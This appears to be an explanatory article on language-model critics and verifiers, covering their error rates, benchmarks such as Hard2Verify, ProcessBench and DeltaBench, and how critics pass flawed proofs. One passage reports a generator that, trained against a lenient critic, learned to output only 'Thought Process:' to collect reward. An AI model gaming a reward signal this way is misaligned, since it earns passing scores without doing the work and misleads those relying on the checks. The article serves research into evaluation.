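# How language-model critics and verifiers accept confident but flawed solutions

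## What a model critic does, and the two ways it can be wrong

A model critic is a language model that judges another language model's work, such as a mathematical proof, a chain of reasoning that ends in a number, or a piece of code. Researchers also call it a verifier, judge or grader, and they usually call the model that wrote the work the generator. Critics have spread because language models write solutions much faster than people can check them, and because a proof, unlike a sum, has no short answer that a simple program could compare with a key. A critic can err by passing a wrong solution or by failing a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found that language models mostly lean towards passing wrong work, with some clear exceptions.

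### What goes in and what comes out

A critic receives at least a problem and a proposed solution. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models only a problem and a proof of it. The problems were at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and the models were asked to label each proof Correct or Incorrect and explain why. Other set-ups add a known correct solution, called a reference solution, or only the known final answer. A critic given neither is called reference-free.

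Suppose a generator is asked for the perimeter of a square with sides of 4 metres and answers in two steps. In step 1, it states that the perimeter of a square is its side multiplied by itself. In step 2, it calculates 4 × 4 = 16 and concludes that the perimeter is 16 metres. The answer is right only because a square of side 4 happens to have the same number for its perimeter and its area. The rule in step 1 is wrong, and for a side of 5 metres it would give 25 instead of 20.

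A critic could return only a verdict on this solution, or a written critique, such as a sentence pointing out that step 1 gives the rule for area. It could also label every step as right or wrong, or name only the first wrong step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked critics of competition proofs for step labels and, in a separate test, for the first wrong step. It used the step labels to determine the verdict on the whole solution, counting a solution as wrong if any step was wrong. Step labels need a convention for cases like step 2 of the square solution, which does correct arithmetic on a wrong input. *Hard2Verify* also counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake.

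*PRISM* (2026), a paper on steering a model's reasoning with step scores, includes a critic prompt that begins "You are a strict auditor. Find the earliest mistake." The critic gets the problem, the solution cut into numbered steps, and the proposed answer. For each step, it must return one line with a brief note and a score of +1, 0 or −1, where 0 means correct but trivial. It must then return a line on the final answer. Anything missing, ambiguous or impossible to verify gets −1. The software that reads the output keeps the scores and ignores the notes.

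### Checking the answer and checking the steps

A program that compares 16 with an answer key passes the square solution, but process verification, which checks the reasoning step by step, fails it at step 1. Whether a solution counts as right therefore depends on the standard researchers adopt, and so does every error rate they report for a critic.

Models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning on hard problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 hard physics questions. The errors were the models' own, not planted ones. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false step, about one in six. Most of these errors did little damage, because the generator later repaired them, or they were in side remarks or did not affect the quantity in question. In two solutions, the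 argument for the answer itself failed. One of these had to count how many eigenvalues of a physical system lie below 14, and the generator wrongly claimed that the non-zero values come in exactly equal pairs. The two values that mattered are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both lie below 14, so the count was still right.

The share of flawed solutions that still reach the right answer depends on the kind of task and on how strictly the researchers count errors. In the physics set, it was 22% (24 of the 107 solutions with a false step). In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, it was 49.5%. There a model sometimes used remembered facts instead of the text, and those facts happened to match the answer key.

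### Critics that write and models that only score

Most critics work through the solution in words and then judge it, a procedure that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes as a critique followed by a score. A process reward model usually gives each step a number without writing a critique. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the model reads the solution once and predicts a single token at the end of each step, which the researchers use to get the probability that the step is correct. The score of the whole solution is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and a single step at 0.1 limits the score to at most 0.1, even if every other step is perfect. To get a yes or no for each step, Pandit and colleagues apply a fixed threshold to the scores.

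The line between the two designs is blurry. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one model that only says whether the final answer is correct, another that gives a verdict on each step, and a third that writes a rationale before each step verdict but is still called a process reward model. The important practical differences are that a critic that writes can spend more computation on a difficult solution by reasoning for longer, and that a person can read its objection. Pandit and colleagues argue that process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step is correct, and step 1 of the square solution does very well by that measure.

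### Where people use critics

The simplest use of a critic is to grade models' answers to open-ended questions, which have no answer key. In software, a critic reads a program or a proposed change and reports the bugs it finds, so that a human reviewer can start from a list of them.

Critics also choose among candidates. The generator writes many solutions to the same problem, the critic scores them, and the system returns the one with the top score. Only the ranking matters, so the critic's overall strictness does no harm. But if the critic scores even one wrong solution above all the right ones, the system returns a wrong solution.

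In training, the critic's verdict becomes the generator's reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a proof-writing model trained this way, with a second check on the critic's own claims because critics sometimes report problems that the proof does not have. If the critic's wrong acceptances follow a pattern, training can teach the generator to produce that pattern. Gupta and Joshi's cases include a critic that tended to pass anything with a certain kind of stock opening. After training against it, 94% of the generator's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

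### The two error rates

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that the critic passes. The false rejection rate is the share of right solutions that it fails. Most papers print the complements of these numbers. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of right solutions that the critic accepts, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Hence:

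- false acceptance rate = 1 − TNR
- false rejection rate = 1 − TPR

The same definitions work for single steps. To sum up a critic in one figure, researchers average TPR and TNR in one of two ways:

- balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2
- balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A critic that accepts 95% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.40. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, (0.95 + 0.40) / 2, or 67.5%. Its balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, 0.76 / 1.35, or about 56%. The harmonic mean stays closer to the smaller number, so a lopsided critic scores lower on balanced F1 than on balanced accuracy. A critic that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss, but a balanced F1 of zero.

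Plain accuracy would be a poor guide because it depends on the mix of right and wrong solutions. If nine in ten are wrong, a critic that rejects everything is 90% accurate. The ordinary F1 score also depends on the mix, because it combines TPR with precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right. Pandit and colleagues introduced the name balanced F1 to prevent confusion, since the older benchmark ProcessBench reports the same harmonic mean as F1.

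Papers disagree on what "false positive" means. For Gupta and Joshi, the positive case is a correct solution, so accepting a wrong one is a false positive. Naik and colleagues call the same event a false negative, because for them the positive case is an error in the proof. Yeadon and colleagues also treat an error as the positive case and report sensitivity and specificity, which correspond respectively to TNR and TPR when a correct solution is the positive case. If a paper doesn't define its terms, readers can identify the false rejection rate as the error rate that rises when the researchers make the critic stricter.

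The table gives Yeadon and colleagues' results for eight reference-free critics in these terms. A solution counts as wrong if any step contains a genuine error, and balanced F1 is calculated from the two rates.

| Critic | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.8% | 92.2% | 52.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.4% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 48.7% |
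| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | 26.4% | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.2% | 45.7% | 59.5% | 59.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.4% | 16.3% | 63.2% | 56.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.1% | 10.1% | 64.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1% | 17.8% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Fable 5 | 27.4% | 3.9% | 84.4% | 82.7% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has by far the lowest false acceptance rate, but only because it rejects nearly everything. The two Qwen models are about equally bad at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, yet one errs mainly by rejecting correct solutions and the other mainly by accepting flawed ones. A critic's strictness, meaning its overall tendency to reject, is therefore separate from its skill, and a change in a single error rate could come from either. Even Fable 5, the best of the eight, accepted more than a quarter of the flawed solutions.

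### What a reference answer adds

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the same critics the right final answer and told them it was correct. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the catch rate rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the catch rate changed by −8 points, with a confidence interval from −20 to +3, so there is no sign that the answer helped. A rule that only compares final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on this set, since it would pass all 130 flawless solutions and catch 83 of the 107 flawed ones.

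The sample has only 24 solutions, and the lead author settled the labels of 16 of them. In a further experiment that does not rely on those labels, the researchers gave seven critics 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each wrong answer as the certified correct answer. The catch rate was 66 points lower than when critics had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a critic with no reference answer had identified the exact first wrong step. Given the false answer, the critic passed the solution in 55% of those cases. A high score when given the answer is therefore weak evidence that a critic can follow an argument.

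### What an acceptance is worth

Error rates measure how a critic judges solutions already known to be right or wrong. A person using the critic needs to know how likely an accepted solution is to be right, which also depends on what share of the submitted solutions were right.

Let p be the share of right solutions among all submissions. Accepted solutions come from two sources. Right ones that the critic accepts make up p × TPR of all submissions, and wrong ones that it accepts make up (1 − p) × (1 − TNR). Bayes' rule divides the right ones by the total:

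P(right, given accepted) = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)]

Suppose the critic that accepts 95% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones checks 1,000 submissions. If half are right, it accepts 475 of the 500 right ones and 300 of the 500 wrong ones, so about 61% of the 775 accepted solutions are right. If the problems are harder and only a tenth are right, the same critic accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 540 of the 900 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the 635 accepted solutions are right.

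The reason is clearer in terms of odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is right by TPR / (1 − TNR), which here is 0.95 / 0.60, or only about 1.6. A rejection multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.40, or one eighth, so this lenient critic is informative mostly when it rejects a solution. If only a tenth of submissions are right, an acceptance would have to multiply the odds by 81 for 90% of accepted solutions to be right. With TPR still at 95%, the critic could then accept no more than about 1.2% of wrong solutions.

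When a critic's verdicts are used as training rewards, the relevant measure is Youden's J, which Gupta and Joshi use. It is the TPR minus the false acceptance rate, or 0.35 for this critic. With a reward of 1 for each acceptance, right solutions earn 0.95 on average and wrong ones 0.60. A common training method compares each solution's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, which cancels out the 0.60 that wrong solutions earn anyway. The remaining signal is 35% as strong as that of a perfect checker. This holds only if the errors are random, and those of the critic that favored stock openings were not.

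### History, 2021 to 2023

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a critic to estimate the probability that a solution to a grade-school problem is right, and used it to pick the best of 100 attempts. This improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. But the training labels came from the final answer alone, so solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as right. Results also got worse beyond 400 attempts per problem, probably because the search turned up flawed solutions that the critic wrongly rated highly. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people mark the reasoning as well, and cut the share of right-answer solutions with a faulty step from 14.0%, the best earlier result, to 3.4%. Saunders,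 Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws, though the models still seemed to detect flaws that their critiques left out. Lightman and colleagues then gathered 800,000 human labels on single steps, seeking out solutions that their current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The finished model, choosing among many attempts, solved 78.2% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, clearly more than a critic trained only on final answers.

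Two studies from late 2023 cast doubt on whether models could check themselves. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their own answers without outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Earlier reports of gains had relied on the known answer to decide when to stop revising. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They showed five models 2,186 solutions to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and asked for the first mistake. GPT-4 did best, at 52.87%, while people without special training agreed almost perfectly on the same material. Once a model was told where the mistake was, it could usually repair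 it. In a later study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 64.3% and 92.0% on the same test, depending on the task, against 17.1% to 62.3% for GPT-4. The solutions in that test average between 5 and 25 short steps, and finding a mistake in them takes no expert knowledge.

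## Olympiad proofs graded step by step: the Hard2Verify study

A critic that can find a misplaced word in an alphabetical list may still be unable to judge a proof. In 2025, Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce built Hard2Verify as a harder test of critics than ProcessBench, a benchmark from the year before. Hard2Verify consists of proofs that three of the leading models of the time wrote for recent olympiad problems. Experts labeled every step.

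### ProcessBench, the predecessor

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from four public sets. Of these, 400 solve grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The rest solve competition problems, with 1,000 solutions each for MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and the last two sets are the hardest. Twelve open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families wrote the solutions, and all the errors occurred naturally.

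Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution, using the official solution as a reference. Three had to agree. If the first three did not, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions. The researchers asked only for the earliest error because experts may disagree about whether a later step is wrong when its reasoning is valid but it starts from a wrong value.

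A critic gets the same task and returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. One problem asks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The generator correctly reduced 568° to 208°, but then used the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and replaced cos 208° with cos 28°. The right answer is 152. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, caught the mistake by trying the rule on θ = 30°, where the two sides have opposite signs.

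The score is balanced F1, but a critic gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the right step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes critics that accept the whole solution from critics that reject it but point to the wrong step. On a first-error task, 1 − TNR (true negative rate) counts both failures, so it is only an upper limit on the false acceptance rate.

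ProcessBench also found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with the right final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

ProcessBench soon became too easy in one respect. *OPV* (2025), a paper on training critics for long chains of reasoning, reports that by late 2025 most long-reasoning models scored above 90% F1 at detecting whether a solution contained any error. The paper attributes this to the twelve generators, which were models that answer without long reasoning and make more elementary errors. Most of the problems also have a short final answer, which a critic can work out itself and compare with the solution's. Pandit and colleagues counted only 10.3% of ProcessBench as open-ended, compared with 78.5% of Hard2Verify.

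### The problems, the proofs and the labels

Hard2Verify uses 80 problems from ten competitions, all set or first made public in 2024 or later. Of these, 39 come from the shortlists of candidate problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 12 come from the Putnam, a contest for university students in North America. Hard2Verify excludes problems that depend on a diagram.

GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic each wrote one solution per problem as a series of steps, without web search or code. The team discarded unusable solutions, such as those that packed everything into a few dense steps, and kept 200, with 1,860 steps in total.

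The labelling took more than 500 hours. The team used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had the official solutions and could use software, including language models. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 minutes to review over three rounds.

The annotators graded strictly, counting a step that cites a theorem as correct only if the theorem's conditions hold and the generator applies it correctly. If a step claimed that a second case "follows by a similar argument", they had to check that it does. When a proof left out a case, they marked the step that draws the conclusion as wrong, because the omission has no step of its own to mark.

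The annotators marked 1,080 steps right and 780 wrong. The error rates in the paper imply that 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the 200 and got 4 entirely right.

Hard2Verify also counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. The 158 wrong solutions contain about five wrong steps each, and many of these only inherit an earlier mistake. A critic that misses the original mistake will tend to accept the steps that rest on it too, so one oversight can count several times in the step-level error rates.

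### Three tasks and 29 critics

Hard2Verify tested 23 language models as written critics and six process reward models, all without reference solutions. The critics judged each step of a solution, and those judgments determined the verdict on the whole solution. They also did a separate task in the ProcessBench format, which was to find the first error.

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify both test whether a model can find the first error in a solution. On this task, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, led on ProcessBench with a balanced F1 of 78.3% but scored 37.3% on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to write critiques, fell from 58.0% to 2.5%.

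Llama passed 41 of the 42 right solutions but named the first wrong step in only 2 of the 158 wrong ones. It had shown signs of this weakness on ProcessBench, where it found the first error in 72.5% of the flawed grade-school solutions but only 28.2% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, while accepting over 90% of flawless solutions on all four sets. The process reward model did poorly on both right and wrong solutions, accepting 55.6% of the right ones and locating the first error in 28.1% of the wrong ones. Its result also rests on fewer solutions, because the team used 100 of the 200 to tune the threshold for the process reward models, and the reported rates are consistent with a test on the other 100.

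The exact value of a score this low can easily change. Llama-3.3-70B scored 8.4% when Zhou and colleagues ran it on the same task, which is still a near-total failure to find errors.

### Weak critics accept almost everything

Pandit and colleagues ranked the written critics from strongest to weakest by balanced F1 and plotted TPR and TNR for each. As critics get weaker, TNR falls towards 0 and TPR rises towards 1, because the weakest critics mark nearly every step correct. The table shows the results for nine of the critics as false acceptance and false rejection rates.

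| Critic | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3% | 5.5% | 20.3% | 11.9% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 4.9% | 24.1% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 41.1% | 2.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 63.5% | 3.0% | 52.5% | 2.4% |
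| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.7% | 3.2% | 68.4% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% | 79.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.9% | 1.6% | 83.5% | 2.4% |

A critic rejects a solution if it objects to any part of it, so a critic that wrongly accepts many steps can still reject the solution. False acceptance rates are therefore lower for solutions than for steps. The same rule makes strong critics look harsher on whole solutions. GPT-5 rejects only 5.6% of correct steps, but it rejects 6 of the 42 correct solutions (14.3%). It accepts 10 of the 158 wrong solutions (6.3%). On whole solutions, the two best critics reject correct work at a higher rate than they accept wrong work.

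The paper's main table gives only the two averages for each critic, but they are enough to recover the error rates. Take GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without long reasoning, which has a step-level balanced accuracy of 56.17% and a balanced F1 of 24.66%. Balanced accuracy is half the sum of TPR and TNR, so:

TPR + TNR = 2 × 0.5617 = 1.1234

Balanced F1 is twice the product divided by the sum, so:

TPR × TNR = 0.2466 × 1.1234 / 2 = 0.1385

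Two numbers with this sum and this product are the solutions of x² − 1.1234x + 0.1385 = 0:

x = (1.1234 ± √(1.1234² − 4 × 0.1385)) / 2 = (1.1234 ± 0.8414) / 2

GPT-4.1 accepts about 98% of correct steps and about 86% of wrong ones. The full results in the paper's appendix give a true positive rate (TPR, the share of correct steps accepted) of 98.24% and a true negative rate (TNR, the share of wrong steps rejected) of 14.10%. Solving for the two rates from their averages gives matching values, and the plot of the two rates shows that weak critics have the high TPR.

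GPT-4.1 accepted 1,061 of the 1,080 right steps and 670 of the 780 wrong ones. About 61% of the steps it accepted were right, compared with 58% of all steps, so its approval barely raised the chance that a step was right.

The written critics in this study leaned towards accepting solutions, but the process reward models did not. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted only 4% of the wrong solutions but rejected 82% of the right ones, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rejected 44% of the right ones. With these models, a solution fails if any step scores below the threshold.

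Later work supports that finding. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a range of written critics on Hard2Verify, another olympiad benchmark and a set of university-level problems. They asked for one verdict per proof instead of step labels. On all three sets, strong and weak critics accepted correct proofs at almost the same rate and differed mainly in how many wrong proofs they caught.

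Pandit and colleagues note that the critics' ranking roughly matches their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that checking may require a certain level of solving ability. The study does not test this directly, since stronger models differ from weaker ones in many other ways.

### Two errors that a critic accepted

To see what kinds of mistakes go undetected, the team read critiques written by Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance that accepts about half of the wrong solutions. The model often accepted claims that the generator had only partly justified, and the paper gives two examples.

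The first is Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to problem A6 on the 2023 IMO shortlist. Gemini needed two polynomial expressions to be identical so that it could match their coefficients, but it had shown only that they were equal at one point. Polynomials with different coefficients can be equal at one point. For example, x² and 2x − 1 both equal 1 when x = 1. An annotator marked the step wrong for this reason. Seed-OSS-36B marked it correct, and its critique did not mention the jump from one point to all points.

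The second is Claude Sonnet 4's solution to problem A1 on the 2024 shortlist. One step had to cover every number α that is not an even integer. The generator wrote α as a whole number m plus a fraction β, but handled only the case where m is odd and β is at least 2/3. The annotator objected to the missing case, which includes numbers like 2.2, where m is even and β is 0.2. The step also relied on Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how evenly the fractional parts of an irrational number's multiples are spread. The annotator found that the generator had not stated which estimate it took from the theorem or which multiple it used. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

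The critic had to notice that one step lacked a proof for the remaining points and that the other did not treat the remaining cases. Neither step contains a false calculation. The researchers chose these two examples as illustrations and did not count how many of the accepted errors are omissions like these.

### More thinking, more votes and a different question

Hard2Verify also tests ways to improve critics without changing the model, such as letting them reason for longer. Three of the models have low, medium and high reasoning settings. Moving from low to high raised step-level balanced F1 from 59.7% to 70.9% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5% to 74.6% for gpt-oss-120B, both open models from OpenAI. GPT-5 improved by about an eighth, to 85.8%.

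Hard2Verify also tested whether a vote among many quick checks could replace one careful check. The researchers collected 32 critiques of each solution from gpt-oss-20B on its low setting, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took the majority label for each step, repeating the procedure ten times. However many critiques were used, the vote did no better than a single quick check and much worse than one check on the high setting. The researchers argue that checking a proof is sequential work, so several hurried readings can't replace a careful one. Quick readings may also tend to miss the same errors, in which case the majority misses them too. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar with Qwen3-8B on the first-error task. With a vote of eight, it accepted 92.1% of right solutions, up from 78.6% with a single check, but it located the first error in only 18.8% of wrong ones, up from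 18.0%.

The wording of the request also affected the scores. A critic can name the first wrong step directly, or it can label every step, and the researchers then take the first one it marked wrong. Across the 23 written critics, asking for all the labels raised balanced F1 for 12 and lowered it for 11. GPT-5 rose from 69.7% to 75.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5% to 62.8%, while Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2% to 33.6%. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes critics check the proof more closely, which helps those strong enough to make use of it.

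Splitting the scores into their two parts gives a more mixed picture. The same algebra as for GPT-4.1 recovers the rates behind the step-label results:

| Critic | Right solutions accepted: first-error prompt | Right solutions accepted: step labels | First error located: first-error prompt | First error located: step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 85.7% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 81.0% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
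| gpt-oss-20B | 52.4% | 90.5% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1% | 97.6% | 30.4% | 20.3% |

GPT-5 found more errors and rejected fewer correct solutions when it labelled every step. Gemini found no more errors and improved only because it rejected fewer correct solutions. Seed-OSS-36B became more lenient and lost more from missing errors than it gained from accepting correct solutions. For most of these critics, the new prompt changed strictness at least as much as skill. One possible reason is that asking for the first incorrect step hints that there is one, although that prompt also tells the critic to return −1 if every step is correct.

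The step labels also show that even the best critic, GPT-5, often misplaced the first error. It rejected 148 of the 158 wrong solutions but marked the correct step as the first error in only 107 of them. In the other 41, it put the first error too early or too late. A correct verdict with the wrong location is good enough for filtering solutions, but much less useful for repairing the proof, whether a person or a generator does the repair.

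### Checking one's own work

The three generators also served as critics, so the Hard2Verify study could measure how each judged its own proofs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. The difference was small for GPT-5, but Gemini rejected 7.1% of its own correct steps and 14.9% of GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly all correct steps, regardless of which model had written them.

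The evidence that models favor their own work is weaker for wrong steps. Gemini caught fewer of its own mistakes than of the other models' mistakes. This could be a blind spot, but Gemini's mistakes may simply be harder to spot, since GPT-5 also had its lowest catch rate on Gemini's proofs. All three critics had their highest catch rates on proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators.

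The team then asked whether checking a proof is easier than writing one. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the generator got right with the share that the same model, acting as critic, labelled as the annotators did. The second share was higher on nearly all problems. The team sees this as a hopeful sign that a critic may not need to be as strong as the generator it checks.

The comparison between a model's accuracy as a critic and its accuracy as a generator is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model gets 6 of 10 steps right as a generator and then, as a critic, marks all 10 as correct without reading them. It agrees with the annotators on 6 of the 10, so its two scores are equal before it has done any checking, and it needs only a little skill as a critic to score higher. The result shows that these models check better than a critic that marks every step correct, but not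 that judging a whole proof is easier than writing a correct one.

### How the results have aged

By the time Pandit and colleagues presented the study in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, newer models had replaced most of the ones they tested. Some later studies have run newer critics on the same proofs.

The newest scores come from Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*. Their main project was to train small critics with step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, but they also tested four commercial models for comparison. Their solution-level results are means over three runs:

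| Critic | Balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify, whole solutions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (original study) | 89.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% |

Scores did not improve over the year, but the test conditions differed. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used their own prompt and limited the length of the Claude models' reasoning, whereas GPT-5 had run at its highest setting. They also counted answers in the wrong format as mistakes. They report only the average, so it is unclear whether the newer models lose points by accepting wrong proofs or by rejecting correct ones.

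The same four models scored between 79.8% and 84.9% on ProcessBench, below the 87.9% that Zheng and colleagues reported for OpenAI's o1-mini in 2024. These models are unlikely to be worse than o1-mini at checking school and competition mathematics, so the prompt and the labelling rules probably affect the scores a great deal. For instance, Hard2Verify and ProcessBench treat gaps in an argument differently. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, so a critic that objects to every gap will often flag a step before the labelled error.

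Small critics are improving, mainly through training. Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 37.1% on whole Hard2Verify solutions. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing because malformed answers counted as wrong. After Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained it on the Lean labels, it reached 72.8%. Zhou and colleagues worked with FARE-20B, an open model that its developers had already trained as a critic. They raised its first-error balanced F1 from 41.5% to 51.1% by adjusting its internal activations as it wrote its critique.

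Combining several runs under a strict rule also catches more errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, eight times on each proof with the original step-label prompt and counted a step as wrong if any run marked it wrong. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps, compared with 78.7% for a single run of GPT-5 in the original study, but produced more false alarms.

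Errors in Hard2Verify's labels may now limit what the benchmark can measure. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct but that their own strict checking procedure, with GPT-5 as the critic, had rejected. The critic had found a serious error that the graders missed in 9 of the proofs and a minor one in another 9. Its objection was baseless in only 2. They conclude that existing benchmarks, including Hard2Verify, are no longer reliable for the strongest models. However, the 20 proofs came from the other olympiad benchmark, IMO-GradingBench, and Hard2Verify's labels went through three rounds of review, so its error rate could be lower.

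Even a few wrong labels would matter, because Hard2Verify has only 42 solutions labeled correct, and each one moves the false rejection rate by 2.4 points. GPT-5 rejected six of them. If three of those six were flawed, its false rejection rate would be 7.7% instead of 14.3%.

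## Errors inside long reasoning: the DeltaBench study

The proofs in Hard2Verify are finished texts of about nine steps. Before a reasoning model answers, it writes a much longer and messier working-out, called a trace, with false starts, changes of plan and checks on itself. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, tested whether critics could find mistakes in these traces. The team, mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba, released its benchmark, DeltaBench, in February 2025, eight months before Hard2Verify.

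### The traces and their labels

DeltaBench has 1,236 traces, of which 562 are on mathematics, 373 on programming, 154 on physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 on logic puzzles and other general reasoning. The traces come from three early reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The average trace has 4,418 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest has 13,246.

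Labelling every step would have taken too long, so the researchers used GPT-4 to group neighboring steps into sections, each covering one sub-task, such as analyzing the problem or checking a calculation. The average trace has 16 sections. Annotators with graduate degrees marked whether each section contained an error and whether it helped to reach the right answer. In faulty sections, they also recorded the first wrong step and a correction.

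DeltaBench first checked the final answers automatically and selected the traces that were likely to contain errors, so its traces are not a random sample. It is therefore a good test of how many errors a critic misses, but a poor test of how often a critic rejects a flawless trace.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

A critic reads the whole trace and lists every section it considers faulty. Precision is the share of the listed sections that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the marked sections that the critic listed. DeltaBench calculates F1, the harmonic mean of the two, for each trace and averages the scores over all traces. Unlike balanced F1, this score gives a critic no credit for leaving sound sections off its list.

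In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran newer critics on the same traces. They also tested a "jury" of three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which debated their findings before giving a joint verdict. The table combines results from both studies.

| Critic | Tested | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 2025 | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
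| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 2025 | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| o1-mini | 2025 | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 54.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 65.6% | 42.9% | 47.2% |
| Jury of three gpt-oss-120b | 2026 | 65.7% | 43.7% | 47.9% |

GPT-4-turbo, the best critic in the 2025 DeltaBench study, missed 43% of the faulty sections in an average trace, and more than 60% of the sections it flagged were not on the annotators' list of faulty sections. The reasoning models did no better than the other models. When He and colleagues looked into the weak scores, they found that o1-preview often assumed a trace was correct without checking it thoroughly.

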